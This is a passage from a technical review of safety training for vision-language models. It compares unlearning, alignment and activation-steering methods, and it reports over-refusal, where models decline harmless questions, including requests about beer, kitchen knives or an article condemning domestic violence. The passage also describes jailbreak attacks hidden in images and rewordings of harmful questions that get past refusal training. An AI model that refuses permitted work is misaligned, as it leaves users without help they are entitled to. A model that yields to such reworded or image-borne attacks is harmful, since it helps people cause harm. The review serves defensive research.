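The first part, $\ell_{\text{harm}}$, is the usual answer-token loss on a harmful reply to a harmful request. Because of the minus sign, training lowers the probability of that reply. If the probability of one harmful token falls from 0.5 to 0.01, $\ell_{\text{harm}}$ rises from 0.69 to 4.6 and the total loss drops by almost 2. The negated term has no lower limit, so on its own it could keep changing the weights until the model wrote gibberish.

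The other two parts keep the replies usable. The refusal loss, $\ell_{\text{refuse}}$, teaches the model to answer the same harmful request with a sentence such as "I cannot assist with this". The last term, a KL penalty like the one described earlier, keeps the model's replies to ordinary requests close to the original model's. Because the method gives the model a refusal to imitate, it combines unlearning with ordinary refusal training.

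The harmful questions and replies came from PKU-SafeRLHF, a text safety dataset, and the ordinary questions came from TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. Training ran for 1,000 steps with a batch size of two. The team then tested the models on new text questions from PKU-SafeRLHF and on two sets of attacks with images. Jailbreak in Pieces pairs instructions with pictures of things such as weapons and drug equipment. JailBreakV collects attacks from eight sources, some of them similar to FigStep.

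The table below gives two scores for each test, the first from Llama Guard and the second from refusal phrases.

| Model and training | Harmful text | Jailbreak in Pieces | JailBreakV subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, original | 16.2% / 48.4% | 75.7% / 91.0% | 37.5% / 66.4% |
| with textual unlearning | 6.0% / 3.6% | 7.5% / 8.0% | 1.8% / 5.1% |
| with refusals of JailBreakV attacks | 9.8% / 24.4% | 7.9% / 8.3% | 6.8% / 0% |
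| LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral-7B, original | 12.2% / 47.6% | 54.9% / 68.1% | 40.7% / 64.6% |
| with textual unlearning | 5.9% / 1.8% | 2.1% / 1.4% | 1.6% / 4.9% |

Textual unlearning brought all attack success rates (ASRs) below 8% under every scoring rule. VQAv2 accuracy hardly changed, going from 68.17% to 68.54% for LLaVA-1.5 and from 75.65% to 75.54% for LLaVA-NeXT. Text answers got somewhat worse, as measured by a reward model on new TruthfulQA questions. LLaVA-1.5's score fell from 0.49 to 0.31, and LLaVA-NeXT's fell only from 1.25 to 1.20.

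The team did not test for over-refusal, which could easily go undetected in VQAv2 accuracy. The KL term should limit refusals of requests like those in TruthfulQA, but the training data included no harmless requests chosen because they resemble harmful ones.

### The claim that image data adds nothing

Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that multimodal unlearning, which uses pictures as well as text, offers no benefit over textual unlearning and takes up to six times as much computing time. After they trained LLaVA-1.5 this way, Jailbreak in Pieces attacks succeeded 28.5% of the time, as judged by Llama Guard, compared with 7.5% after textual unlearning. Training took 14.7 hours on one L4 GPU, compared with 2.2 hours for textual unlearning.

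The comparison changes the topics of the training data as well as its form. The harmful image data came only from FigStep, which covers ten topics in a single visual format, while PKU-SafeRLHF is much broader. The team acknowledges that poor coverage could explain the weaker result, and concludes that the range of harms in the data matters more than whether it includes images. The evidence supports this conclusion better than the stronger claim of "no benefit".

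The results with JailBreakV support the same conclusion. Training LLaVA-1.5 on ordinary refusals of these more varied image attacks gave an ASR of 7.9% on Jailbreak in Pieces, almost the same as with textual unlearning. A fairer test of the value of images would render one set of harmful questions as pictures, then compare training on the text, the pictures and both.

The sixfold increase in training time is small in absolute terms. Each image adds 576 tokens to LLaVA-1.5's input, so examples with images take longer to train on than short text questions. Even so, Zong and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on VLGuard in under an hour on two faster GPUs. Collecting a broad set of harmful images would probably cost a developer more than training on it.

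### Why the two teams disagree

Both teams tested LLaVA-1.5-7B, so the choice of model can't explain why their results differ. Different scoring methods explain part of the gap on FigStep. Chakraborty and colleagues had three volunteers rate replies without knowing which model had written them, and the volunteers judged 53.84% of the original model's FigStep replies harmful. Zong and colleagues, who scored replies by checking for refusal phrases, reported 90.4%. Many of the replies they counted as successful attacks may therefore have been harmless, including some from the model trained on text refusals.

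The volunteers' ASR for the model with textual unlearning was 5.7%, so a large difference remains even on the same benchmark. The figure is imprecise because each volunteer rated only 252 replies across five models and three tests, or about 17 replies per figure if split evenly. But chance is a poor explanation for a fall from 53.84% to 5.7%.

The other image tests may have been easier for a model with text safety. If the typed words make a request harmful, a model can refuse it without understanding the picture. This problem is known as visual leakage. One of Chakraborty and colleagues' sample prompts has an image but asks in plain words for help scamming homeowners with a fake energy audit. Another asks how to get the objects in a picture onto a plane without detection. A low ASR on such requests shows that the model's text safety still works when an image is present, but it is weak evidence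 of how the model handles harm that appears only in the picture.

*Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Xiao, Cui and colleagues, 2026) reports a small test of Qwen3-VL-8B in which 98.3% of replies were safe when the harmful cue was in the text, but only 53.3% were safe when the cue was in the image and the text was harmless. A benchmark made mostly of requests with the cue in the text would make this model seem almost completely safe.

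Leakage can't explain the FigStep result, however, because the typed part of a FigStep prompt contains only an instruction to fill in a numbered list. A better explanation is that LLaVA often begins by copying the list's title from the picture, which puts the harmful request into text as part of the model's own reply. Ordinary refusal training mostly teaches a model how to begin a reply. Textual unlearning also lowers the probability of harmful words later in the reply, so it can still take effect after the title. In one sample, the unlearned model writes a heading about producing fake passports, then adds that making them is unethical and illegal and that it cannot assist.

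Chakraborty and colleagues describe this ability to turn away from harm partway through a reply as an advantage of unlearning, though they support this only with examples. The ability would also explain some scoring errors they found, in which Llama Guard marks a reply as harmful when the model has only read out the title and stopped.

The ordinary data also differed. The unlearning run used no images, so it had no compliant image examples that could teach the model to refuse only on text. Adding LLaVA's image examples to the textual unlearning run would show how much this matters. If the FigStep ASR stayed low, the loss would be the more likely cause of the disagreement.

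### Where images lose the refusal signal

A picture of a gun rarely prompts the model to write a harmful title, so textual unlearning has less harmful text to suppress. In *Cross-Modal Safety Mechanism Transfer in Large Vision-Language Models*, Xu, Pang and colleagues (2024) studied this harder case with 20,531 images of guns, knives, alcohol, cigarettes, insulting gestures, pornography and blood. They made a caption for each picture, gave models either the picture or the caption, and asked for a description of its toxic content. They measured the defence success rate, which is the share of inputs for which the model avoids a toxic reply, according to a judge model.

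Three vision-language models scored within 3 points of their backbones on the captions. None succeeded more than 6% of the time on the pictures. Xu and colleagues conclude that training on images preserves text safety but doesn't extend it to vision. The first half of this conclusion conflicts with the safety losses that other teams measured on text, perhaps because describing a toxic caption is a different task from carrying out a harmful instruction.

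To find out where refusals begin, the team read a prediction of the next word from each layer $j$ of the network. They multiplied the layer's hidden state $H_j$ by the matrix $W$ that normally converts the final hidden state into word scores, and measured how the prediction changed from one layer to the next:

$$P_j(x) = \text{softmax}(W H_j)_x, \qquad D_j(x) = \log \frac{P_j(x)}{P_{j-1}(x)}.$$

If the probability of "sorry" rises from 0.001 to 0.05 between two layers, $D_j$ is 3.9. A word that rises from 0.2 to 0.3 scores 0.4, even though it is still more likely than "sorry". The team took the first layer where an apologetic word had the highest $D_j$ as the start of the refusal. Attention to the harmful words peaked in the same layers, and blocking that attention there reduced refusals more than blocking it elsewhere.

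In these layers, a picture's average hidden state was much less similar to its caption's than the team expected from CLIP, an encoder that places matching pictures and captions close together. Xu and colleagues argue that the layers can't detect the harm because the image reaches them in an unfamiliar form. To test this, they added the caption's average hidden state to the state of every image token. The models refused more often, especially when the team did this in the refusal layers.

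This test shows that the refusal layers still work when there is an image, but it is weaker evidence about the cause of the failure. Adding the caption's hidden state gives the model information from harmful text, which it could already refuse. The comparison with CLIP is also hard to interpret, because similarities in two networks may not be on the same scale.

### Text-Guided Alignment

Xu and colleagues' remedy, Text-Guided Alignment (TGA), changes visual training so that an image's hidden states come closer to those of text with the same meaning. It pairs each training image with a caption written by LLaVA-1.5-13B and with the closest match a retrieval model finds among about 1.16 million texts, nearly all captions of other images.

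The model first processes the caption alone. It then processes the retrieved text, the image and the instruction together. Let $C_j$, $R_j$ and $I_j$ be the average hidden states of the caption, the retrieved text and the image in layer $j$. The alignment loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{guide}} = \sum_j \left[-\cos(I_j, C_j) + \log\left(1 + e^{-(\cos(I_j, C_j) - \cos(R_j, C_j))}\right)\right].$$

The first term rewards similarity between the image and its own caption. The second adds a penalty that grows if the retrieved text is closer to the caption than the image is. This discourages the model from copying the meaning of the retrieved text, which usually describes a slightly different picture. Suppose the retrieved text has a similarity of 0.6 to the caption. The layer then contributes 0.55 to the loss if the image's similarity is 0.3, and −0.20 if it is 0.8. Training adds this loss to the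 usual one on answer tokens.

The team built the model on Mistral-7B with LLaVA-1.5's training data. They trained only the projector in the first stage and all the weights in the second. The table compares the backbone's defence success rates on captions with those of two vision-language models on pictures.

| Subject | Mistral-7B, captions | LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral-7B, pictures | TGA, pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
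| Guns | 52.46% | 1.95% | 30.83% |
| Knives | 45.91% | 1.22% | 29.42% |
| Insulting gestures | 43.18% | 0.78% | 22.73% |
| Alcohol | 32.52% | 0.25% | 17.92% |
| Pornography | 27.45% | 1.05% | 20.65% |
| Cigarettes | 22.57% | 0.17% | 17.29% |
| Blood | 12.31% | 0.56% | 9.48% |

TGA recovered between half and three-quarters of the backbone's success rate on text without any training on refusals of harmful images, which is good evidence that some text safety can carry over to images. It is still a weak defence, since it failed on 69% to 91% of the harmful images. Mistral, the only backbone Xu and colleagues tried, had low text safety itself, and a better-trained backbone might give a better result. Xu and colleagues also compared TGA with a version of Chakraborty and colleagues' unlearning, which succeeded on 4% to 21% of the images. They call this version textual unlearning, but their table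 uses the label that Chakraborty and colleagues gave to the version trained on FigStep's images.

The model can also use retrieved text when it answers a user. The retrieval collection includes 5,000 toxic texts, so a harmful picture might bring up a harmful passage, and the model might then be refusing the passage rather than the picture. This is unlikely to be the main cause, because in the team's checks retrieved text did little to make an ordinary LLaVA-1.5 model safer, and TGA was still safer than that model without retrieved text.

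TGA did not weaken the model's visual skills. It scored 71.7% on ScienceQA, compared with 67.9% for a LLaVA-1.5 model trained on the same backbone and data, and the two were within 0.3 points of each other on POPE and SEED-Bench. However, the safety metric rewards a model for declining to describe a bottle of beer or a kitchen knife, which many users would consider over-refusal. TGA also requires a developer to repeat the whole visual training, so it can't easily repair a finished model.

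### Moving harmful images across the refusal boundary

*MMAligner* (2026) repairs finished models by changing their weights with LoRA. It first finds a direction in the hidden states that separates harmful text the model refuses from harmless text. It then takes 20 harmless requests with images and shifts their hidden states along this direction until the model refuses. The median shift needed, $\tau$, serves as an estimate of the refusal boundary.

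With a push of that size, four models refused 68% to 92% of harmless image requests. An equal push in the opposite direction or at right angles had much less effect, so disturbance alone doesn't explain the refusals. Most harmful image requests fell short of the boundary. On Qwen2.5-VL, 91.56% of harmful text requests were beyond it, but only 42.59% of the versions with images were. On LLaVA-1.5, the figures were 31.89% and 0%.

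The team concludes that the safety mechanism from text training survives but that harmful images fail to activate it. Their experiment shows that the mechanism for producing refusals survives, but not that the model recognises harm in the image, because the same push made it refuse harmless requests too. An experiment that trained only the projector and left the backbone's weights unchanged adds some support. Training on 200 harmful and 200 harmless image requests raised the average refusal rate on MM-SafetyBench from about 38% to 71%, but lowered MMBench scores by about 10%.

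MMAligner trains the model on the same small dataset. If $s(x)$ is how far a request lies along the refusal direction and $\delta(x) = s(x) - \tau$, the loss for harmful image requests combines two terms:

$$\lambda_1 \log\left(1 + e^{-\delta(x)}\right) + \lambda_2 \max(0, \delta(x))^2.$$

The first term moves the request across the boundary, and the second stops it from going too far. With equal weights, the loss is lowest at a $\delta$ of about 0.22, just past the boundary. Other terms keep the hidden states of harmless image requests close to their original values. Without the first term, refusals of harmful requests fell to between 20% and 81%. Without the second term, refusals reached 100%, but MMBench scores fell.

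With the full method, all four models refused at least 99% of harmful requests on MM-SafetyBench and VLGuard, and they refused an average of 98.5% of jailbreaks from JailBreakV. Scores fell by an average of about 1.1% on MMBench and about 1.6% on MMStar. These two benchmarks revealed severe over-refusal in models trained with Wang and colleagues' recipe, but they could miss a milder form.

The paper's baseline refusal rates for LLaVA-1.5 are inconsistent. It first reports 0.62% on 972 harmful image requests (six refusals), then 25.39% on 772 of the same requests (196 refusals), so the prompts or the scoring must have changed in between. The improvement to a 100% refusal rate is much larger than this discrepancy, so the main result still holds.

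The claims made for MMAligner cover only harm that can also appear in text, such as a typed request turned into a picture. Its success therefore doesn't show that text safety can protect against purely visual dangers.

### Correcting the hidden states at inference

Two other methods from 2026 leave the model's weights unchanged and adjust its hidden states while it processes a request. *Safety Geometry Collapse in Multimodal LLMs and Adaptive Drift Correction* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) studies models that accept images, audio and text, and explains failed refusals differently from *MMAligner*. In *MMAligner*'s account, the boundary between requests the model refuses and those it answers still works, but harmful images fall on the wrong side of it. According to Guo and colleagues, the boundary itself becomes less reliable, because images and audio make the two kinds of request harder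 to tell apart along the refusal direction.

The team first measured the average shift in hidden states when a request changed from text to another form. They removed the part of this shift that lay along the refusal direction, which left a drift vector $g$ at right angles to it. Subtracting some of that drift,

$$h' = h - \lambda g,$$

doesn't directly push the model towards refusal in that layer. Yet later layers moved towards refusal anyway, and they moved much further for harmful requests than for harmless ones. This is stronger evidence of hidden recognition than a push along the refusal direction, because the correction itself contains no instruction to refuse.

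Large corrections reduced the models' general ability, so the team's method, ReGap, adjusts the strength of the correction for each request. It first runs the model with a small correction and measures how far this moves the model towards refusal. If the movement is large, ReGap applies a strong correction before the model answers. Otherwise, it applies a weak one.

On MM-SafetyBench, ReGap lowered the ASR from 76.8% to 14.2% on Qwen2.5-Omni-3B and from 58.1% to 36.3% on Qwen3-Omni-30B, but only from 69.8% to 65.4% on MiniCPM-o-4.5. It did better on the image requests of Omni-SafetyBench, where MiniCPM's ASR fell from 86.4% to 30.6%. The team had estimated the drift from other examples in Omni-SafetyBench, so the correction may depend on the kind of request used to calibrate it. Accuracy on MMMU-Pro, a harder version of MMMU, rose slightly on all three models. The method requires an additional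 pass through the model for each request, and anyone who runs an open model can leave it out.

Xiao and colleagues examined 200 failures by Qwen3-VL-8B on requests that become harmful only when harmless text is combined with a picture. In 37% of them, the reply did not take into account the danger in the picture. In the other 63%, the model used the risky content but did not treat it as a safety concern. For example, it identified an object as a firearm and then advised the user on swapping its parts. Making images look more like text to the backbone might help with the first kind of failure, but it is less obvious how it would help with the second, where the model had already named the danger.

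SRT starts with a vector, the average difference between the hidden states of harmful text requests that the model refuses and those of risky image requests that it answers. At most layers, adding this vector also increased refusals of harmless requests. At layer 16 of Qwen3-VL, just before the layers where refusals form, it affected risky requests much more than harmless ones. SRT trains the vector from such a layer to keep its effect on risky requests and reduce its effect on harmless ones, then adds it to the hidden states whenever the model runs. SRT reportedly improved safety on several benchmarks while preserving utility.

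SRT gets its signal from text, but it needs examples of risky image requests to choose and refine the vector. MMAligner and ReGap also use harmful requests with images, MMAligner for training and ReGap for calibration. So although all three methods draw on the backbone's text safety, none shows that examples of harmful text alone are enough to protect a model against harmful images.

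## Shortcuts in refusal data and unlearning as an alternative

VLGuard's test questions are worded much like its training questions. When Chen and colleagues slightly reworded the test questions in *Safety Mirage*, LLaVA-1.5-7B trained with VLGuard answered more than half of the harmful questions and refused nearly all of the harmless ones. They attribute both failures to patterns in the refusal data and propose unlearning instead. Unlearned models did much better on reworded questions, but the safest of them responded to most harmful requests with irrelevant text.

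### Wording that predicts the refusal

A spurious correlation is a link between a feature and a label that holds in the training data but has nothing to do with why the label is right. For example, an image classifier may learn to recognise an object by its usual background. In safety data, the label is the kind of answer (a refusal or an ordinary reply), and the misleading feature can be a common word. Chen and colleagues found one word in more than 80% of VLGuard's harmless questions and another only in its harmful ones, though neither word is related to harm.

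The earlier sketch of refusal can include this effect with one more term:

$$P(\text{refuse} \mid x) = \sigma(h(x) + b + w(x)),$$

where $w(x)$ depends only on the wording of the request. If harmful requests are nearly always worded one way and harmless ones another, a larger gap in $w$ lowers the training loss just as well as a larger gap in $h$, the signal of harm. Wording may also be easier to learn, since recognising harm can require understanding the picture. A test set with the same habits of wording can't show which of the two the model learned.

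### Refusals before and after rewording

The table gives the results for the fully fine-tuned 7B model on VLGuard. A reworded attack counts as successful if any of three reworded versions gets an unsafe reply. Refusals of harmless questions are counted using a single rewording. The last two rows show the unlearned models, whose training is explained below.

| LLaVA-1.5-7B | ASR, original wording | ASR, best of three rewordings | Harmless questions refused, original wording | Harmless questions refused, reworded | VQAv2 accuracy |
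|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 64.25% | 90.27% | 0.36% | 0.36% | 78.53% |
| VLGuard, mixed | 0.23% | 54.98% | 4.48% | 91.76% | 78.23% |
| VLGuard, post-hoc | 0.23% | 46.83% | 2.69% | 90.83% | 78.03% |
| Unlearning, NPO | 2.49% | 12.92% | 2.51% | 11.69% | 77.34% |
| Unlearning, RMU | 1.29% | 10.18% | 1.25% | 7.56% | 77.04% |

Part of the mixed model's rise from 0.23% to 54.98% comes from the number of tries. With one rewording, its ASR was 24.66% (29% elsewhere in the paper). Three independent tries at 24.66% would succeed about 57% of the time, close to the reported 54.98%. Because the judge model checks relevance rather than harm, a rewording that made a request milder could also count as a successful attack. This may partly explain why the ASR of the model without safety training also rose, from 64.25% to 74.43% with one rewording.

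The result for harmless questions is harder to explain away. One small change of wording raised the mixed model's refusal rate on them from 4.48% to 91.76%. After one rewording, it refused only 70.14% of the harmful requests, so it was then more likely to refuse a harmless question than a harmful one.

These figures allow an estimate of how much the model relied on wording. Rewording lowered the log-odds of refusal by 5.2 for harmful requests and raised them by 5.5 for harmless ones. When the wording was similar, the log-odds of refusal were about 3.8 higher for harmful requests than for harmless ones. The estimate is imprecise, partly because the mixed model originally answered only one of the 442 harmful requests. Still, it suggests that wording mattered more than harm but that the model had learned something about both. "Mirage" is therefore too strong a word for VLGuard's effect, especially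 since the model without safety training refused only 3.62% of the same reworded requests.

The weakness also appeared on other tests. The mixed model's ASR rose from 0.60% to 48.81% on MM-SafetyBench and from 0% to 20% on FigStep, again with the best of three tries. The rise may be smaller on FigStep because its harmful words are in the picture, so changing the typed text doesn't affect them. The mixed model also refused 68.68% of SPA-VL's harmless questions even in their original wording, compared with 14.72% for the original LLaVA. VLGuard's own harmless questions hadn't exposed this over-refusal, since the model refused only 4.48% of them.

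### Evidence that the words are responsible

Rewording changes a whole sentence, so Chen and colleagues tested whether the suspect words were responsible. They first paraphrased the harmful requests without adding the word common in harmless questions, and these versions still failed as attacks. They also replaced individual words with a blank placeholder and measured how the probability of a refusal changed. Masking the word associated with ordinary answers made the model much more likely to refuse a harmful request, and masking the word associated with refusals made it less likely to refuse a harmless question.

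The shortcut was mainly in the text, since changing the pictures made almost no difference. With added noise, blur or altered colours, the mixed model's ASR after rewording stayed between 54.08% and 54.75%.

A LLaVA model trained on SPA-VL's preference pairs with PPO had a similar weakness. One rewording raised its ASR from about 12% to nearly 30% and its refusals of harmless questions from about 39% to nearly 79%. The word that made the VLGuard model more compliant made this one refuse more. A word's effect therefore depends on the training data, as expected if the model learned a shortcut.

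The explanation for SPA-VL is less convincing. The word that weakened refusals there was rare in the training data, whereas the one in VLGuard was very common in harmless questions. If both rare and common words can weaken refusals, counting words won't reliably predict which ones will. Masking has a similar limit, because it shows that the finished model relies on a word but not how it came to do so. The most direct test would be to retrain the model on VLGuard after balancing the wording of its harmful and harmless questions, but the team does not report doing this.

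### Two ways to unlearn harmful replies

Chen and colleagues used two unlearning losses, both developed for text models, for $\ell_u$ in the general safety objective. They let the original LLaVA answer VLGuard's harmful requests and used Llama-2-13B-Chat to pick out the most harmful replies as targets.

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful material:

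$$\ell_u = \mathbb{E}_{x \in D_u}\left[\lVert M_\theta(x) - c\,v \rVert_2^2\right].$$

Here $x$ is a harmful request together with its reply, $M_\theta(x)$ is the hidden state in early layers (4, 5 and 6), $v$ is a random vector and $c$ is a scale, set to 10. Training pulls the hidden states for harmful material towards the same random vector. Later layers then receive little information about the request, so the model can't easily write a relevant answer.

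Negative preference optimization (NPO) works on the model's output probabilities. It resembles DPO with the better reply removed, so that only the worse one remains:

$$\ell_u = -\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{x \in D_u}\left[\log \sigma(-\beta\rho(x))\right], \qquad \rho(x) = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)}.$$

As in DPO, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ belongs to a frozen copy of the original model. The slope of the loss with respect to $\rho$ is $2\sigma(\beta\rho)$. With the team's $\beta$ of 0.6, the slope falls from 1 at the start, where $\rho$ is zero, to about 0.09 when $\rho$ reaches −5. The slope therefore becomes small once the unsafe reply is unlikely, which does not happen with the negated loss used in textual unlearning.

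Neither loss specifies what the model should write instead, and either can damage ordinary skills. According to the team, applying them directly often made vision-language models unstable or caused them to collapse. The retain loss therefore has two parts with equal weight:

$$\ell_r = \ell_{\text{answer}} + \ell_{\text{keep}}.$$

The first part is the usual answer-token loss on LLaVA's training data and VLGuard's harmless questions. For RMU, the second part keeps the hidden states for this material close to those of the original model:

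$$\ell_{\text{keep}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \in D_r}\left[\lVert M_\theta(x) - M_{\theta_{\text{ref}}}(x) \rVert_2^2\right].$$

For NPO, it is the unlearning loss with the sign of $\rho$ reversed, which discourages the model from making the retained examples less likely.

Chen and colleagues call unlearning "label-free" because it uses no refusals as targets, and they argue that this prevents shortcuts. However, someone still has to sort the examples into harmful and retained ones, and the same words still predict an example's group. RMU could learn to scramble any question that contains a suspicious word, and the extent to which it does so has to be measured.

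### How well unlearning worked

By the team's measures, the unlearned models relied on wording much less. Rewording raised RMU's ASR from 1.29% to 10.18% and its refusals of harmless questions from 1.25% to 7.56%. Unlearning slightly reduced visual accuracy on most tests. Compared with the original LLaVA, the RMU model lost 1.5 points on VQAv2, 1.8 on ScienceQA and 1.3 on TextVQA, which asks about text in pictures. Its VizWiz score hardly changed.

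Refusal training still did slightly better on requests in their original wording. On SPA-VL, rewording raised the mixed model's ASR from 14.34% to 37.73% and RMU's from 17.73% to 22.64%. RMU also refused far fewer of SPA-VL's harmless questions in their original wording, 18.11% compared with the mixed model's 68.68%.

Developers can trade some safety for utility by unlearning less. When RMU used a random tenth of the safety data, the resulting model's VQAv2 accuracy was 78.32%, nearly the same as the original model's, but its attack success rate was 7.51% before rewording and 22.12% after.

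The comparison has two limitations. First, the team chose the rewordings by studying the data that gave the refusal-trained models their shortcuts, and an attacker who studied the unlearned models might find other weaknesses. In the version published at ICLR 2026, Chen and colleagues partly address this by adding attacks that use automatically optimised strings of text, and report that unlearning remained robust. Second, the unlearned models were trained with a retain loss that tied them to the original model, while the refusal-trained models were not. Adding the same loss to refusal training would show whether the improvement comes from leaving out refusals or from staying closer to the original model.

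Unlearning can also cause over-refusal. *SafeEraser* (2025) tested existing unlearning methods on LLaVA with 28,800 question-answer pairs about 3,000 images and found that the methods often suppressed too much, including answers to safe questions. Adding another loss reduced refusals of safe questions by 79.5% on the 7B and 13B models. The low refusal rates in *Safety Mirage* may therefore depend on its particular losses and retained data.

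### Irrelevant answers and refusals

A low ASR can come from very different behaviour. Chen and colleagues sorted replies to VLGuard's harmful requests into three groups.

| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Unsafe | Irrelevant | Refused | Unsafe, one rewording | Irrelevant, one rewording | Refused, one rewording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 64.25% | 30.09% | 5.66% | 74.43% | 21.95% | 3.62% |
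| VLGuard, mixed | 0.23% | 0% | 99.77% | 24.66% | 5.20% | 70.14% |
| NPO | 2.49% | 46.42% | 51.09% | 6.99% | 48.72% | 44.29% |
| RMU | 1.29% | 93.96% | 4.75% | 5.06% | 89.29% | 5.65% |

The RMU model gave irrelevant replies to 94% of harmful requests and refused about 5%. The team calls the irrelevant replies "irrelevant or neutral", but the judge's instructions also count vague, poorly written or nonsensical text as irrelevant, and the results don't separate a polite change of subject from gibberish. Some gibberish would be unsurprising, because RMU pushes hidden states towards a random vector.

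The model trained with NPO refused half of the harmful requests, up from 5.66%, although the loss gave it no refusals to imitate. One explanation is that a refusal was already the backbone's most likely reply after a compliant one, so it emerged when training suppressed compliance. That would fit Wang and colleagues' view that visual training hides a model's safety without erasing it.

Irrelevant text can prevent misuse as well as a refusal does, since neither helps the user cause harm. But it is worse for most users. A refusal makes clear that the model won't help, and a good one gives a reason or suggests somewhere else to turn. A person who mentions self-harm and receives an unrelated paragraph isn't told that the model won't help, why, or where else to turn. Developers may also mistake irrelevant text for an ordinary malfunction and not notice that a safeguard has blocked something.

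The problem is more serious when the model mistakes a harmless question for a harmful one. A refusal-trained model would decline, and the user could rephrase. An RMU model would more likely give a useless or wrong answer, which isn't included in the over-refusal score because it isn't a refusal. The rise from 1.25% to 7.56% after rewording may therefore understate how often RMU ruins answers to harmless questions. Chen and colleagues report irrelevant replies only for harmful requests. The most important figure missing from their study is the number of irrelevant replies to harmless questions, before and after rewording. Accuracy on VQAv2 can't replace this figure, just as it can't replace a measure of over-refusal.

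Research on unlearning personal facts has found similar problems. In *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning*, Chen, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue that suppression often leads models to invent plausible answers, while refusal training leaves the knowledge in place. In their test, NPO was meant to make LLaVA-1.5-7B forget facts about fictitious people, but the model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about those facts fell only from 51.67% to 43.33%.

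Their own method trains the two behaviours separately. An NPO-style loss acts only on the words that contain the forbidden fact. The model learns how to say that the information is unavailable from a frozen copy of itself, which is prompted to treat it as unavailable. Accuracy on the forgotten facts fell to 19.17%. Applying this method to harmful requests would need some changes, because a model that declines to help with a weapon shouldn't merely claim that it doesn't know the answer.

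A simpler compromise is to add a refusal target to the unlearning loss, as Chakraborty and colleagues did with text and *One Modality to Forget Them All* (2026) does for vision-language models. This would probably produce clearer replies, but it would bring back refusals as training targets, so developers would need to test for shortcuts again.

OpenAI has adopted another alternative to plain refusals. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes training GPT-5 Thinking to produce safe output, whereas the earlier o3 was trained to refuse. This approach allows partial help, such as general safety advice. If the goal is to help as far as is safe, an irrelevant reply is a poor result even if it is harmless.

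### Varying the wording of the refusal data

If uneven wording causes the shortcut, developers could fix the data and keep the refusals. The strongest evidence for this comes from text models. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o remove the harmful part of each harmful training question. They trained an uncensored Llama-3 model to refuse the original questions, with ordinary examples mixed in. The model also refused 71.37% of the harmless versions, and 45.38% of versions rewritten to be much less similar.

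The team then trained the model to answer harmless questions that closely matched the harmful ones. Training on 248 of these reduced over-refusal more than training on about 22,000 general examples from Alpaca. On a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, the model refused 59.21% with the matched examples and 99.85% with Alpaca. On school mathematics, it refused 0.99% and 95.75%, respectively. However, the matched examples raised ASR on SorryBench from 1.36% to 7.95%, and the model still refused far more of the dangerous-sounding questions than the 16.83% it had refused before safety training.

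Matching the wording of harmless examples to that of harmful ones thus seems to matter more than adding a lot of ordinary data. Shayegani and colleagues' experiment with pointing requests also supports this. Xue and colleagues did not test whether matched data also makes harmful rewordings less effective, but the higher attack success rate is a reason to test it.

Images allow an even closer match. In *ContraSafe-VL*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built 10,115 pairs of examples in which the question is the same but one picture makes it harmful and the other makes it harmless. Within a pair, a model can't predict the right response from the wording. To avoid creating a new shortcut in the pictures, they edited some harmful scenes to make them harmless and some harmless scenes to make them harmful, so signs of editing appear in both kinds of picture.

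Training Qwen2-VL-7B on the full dataset raised its average safety score on eight tests from 71.49% to 96.89%. The trained model refused 6.26% of harmless requests on average, and its average score on three general benchmarks fell by about one point. Removing the pairs and their associated loss gave a worse balance between safety and over-refusal. The safety scores may be somewhat too high, because the model that assigned them also helped label the training data. The paired examples make up only 38% of the dataset, so wording could still predict the response in the rest. Wu and colleagues did not repeat the rewording test, which would be the clearest way to check this.

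Balancing refusal data for one known pattern may leave other shortcuts in place. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) found that, on ordinary visual questions, training on synthetic counterexamples helped models avoid shortcuts they had not seen in training, with some loss of overall performance. This is somewhat encouraging, but no such experiment has yet shown that varied refusal data removes safety shortcuts in general.

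### Evidence beyond LLaVA

The 13B results closely match the 7B results. After rewording, the mixed 13B model's ASR rose from 0.45% to 57.01%, and its refusal rate on harmless questions rose from 4.84% to 92.63%. RMU's ASR rose from 1.29% to 8.96%. LoRA training showed the same pattern at both sizes. However, the two models share a backbone family, image encoder and training data, so their agreement is weak evidence about other designs. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that larger models may behave differently.

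Other models probably share LLaVA's general weakness. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) reports that text models associate a sentence's grammatical form with its topic, and that prompts can exploit this to get around refusals. The paper did not test reasoning models, and it calls its results for GPT-4o and Llama-4 speculative because their training data is unknown. The exact figures from *Safety Mirage* are less likely to apply to other models. VLGuard's questions come from one model and one prompt, whereas developers such as Microsoft now combine several safety datasets, whose different wording patterns may partly cancel out.

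Later work has mostly accepted the finding without repeating the experiment. Yang and colleagues, for example, cite it as a reason to avoid supervised refusal training. There is more independent evidence on the limits of unlearning. In *On the Robustness of Machine Unlearning for Vision-Language Models*, Lin, Jia and colleagues (2026) found that many methods hide the targeted knowledge, which suitable context in a prompt or further training can bring back. A developer who fine-tunes an unlearned model should therefore measure its safety again afterwards.

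## Training models to judge image and question together

Most of the harm in VLGuard is visible in the picture alone or in the words alone, so a model can learn to refuse whenever either looks dangerous. That rule misses harm that arises only from the combination of the two. In *When Helpers Become Hazards*, Lou, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe a user who shows a potted plant on an air conditioner and asks whether it makes the room look better. The photograph and the question are both harmless, but the air conditioner's vibration could shake the pot loose and drop it on someone. The rule also leads models to refuse harmless requests that come with alarming pictures. Wu and colleagues give the example of a model that refuses to write an article condemning domestic violence because the attached image shows sensitive content.

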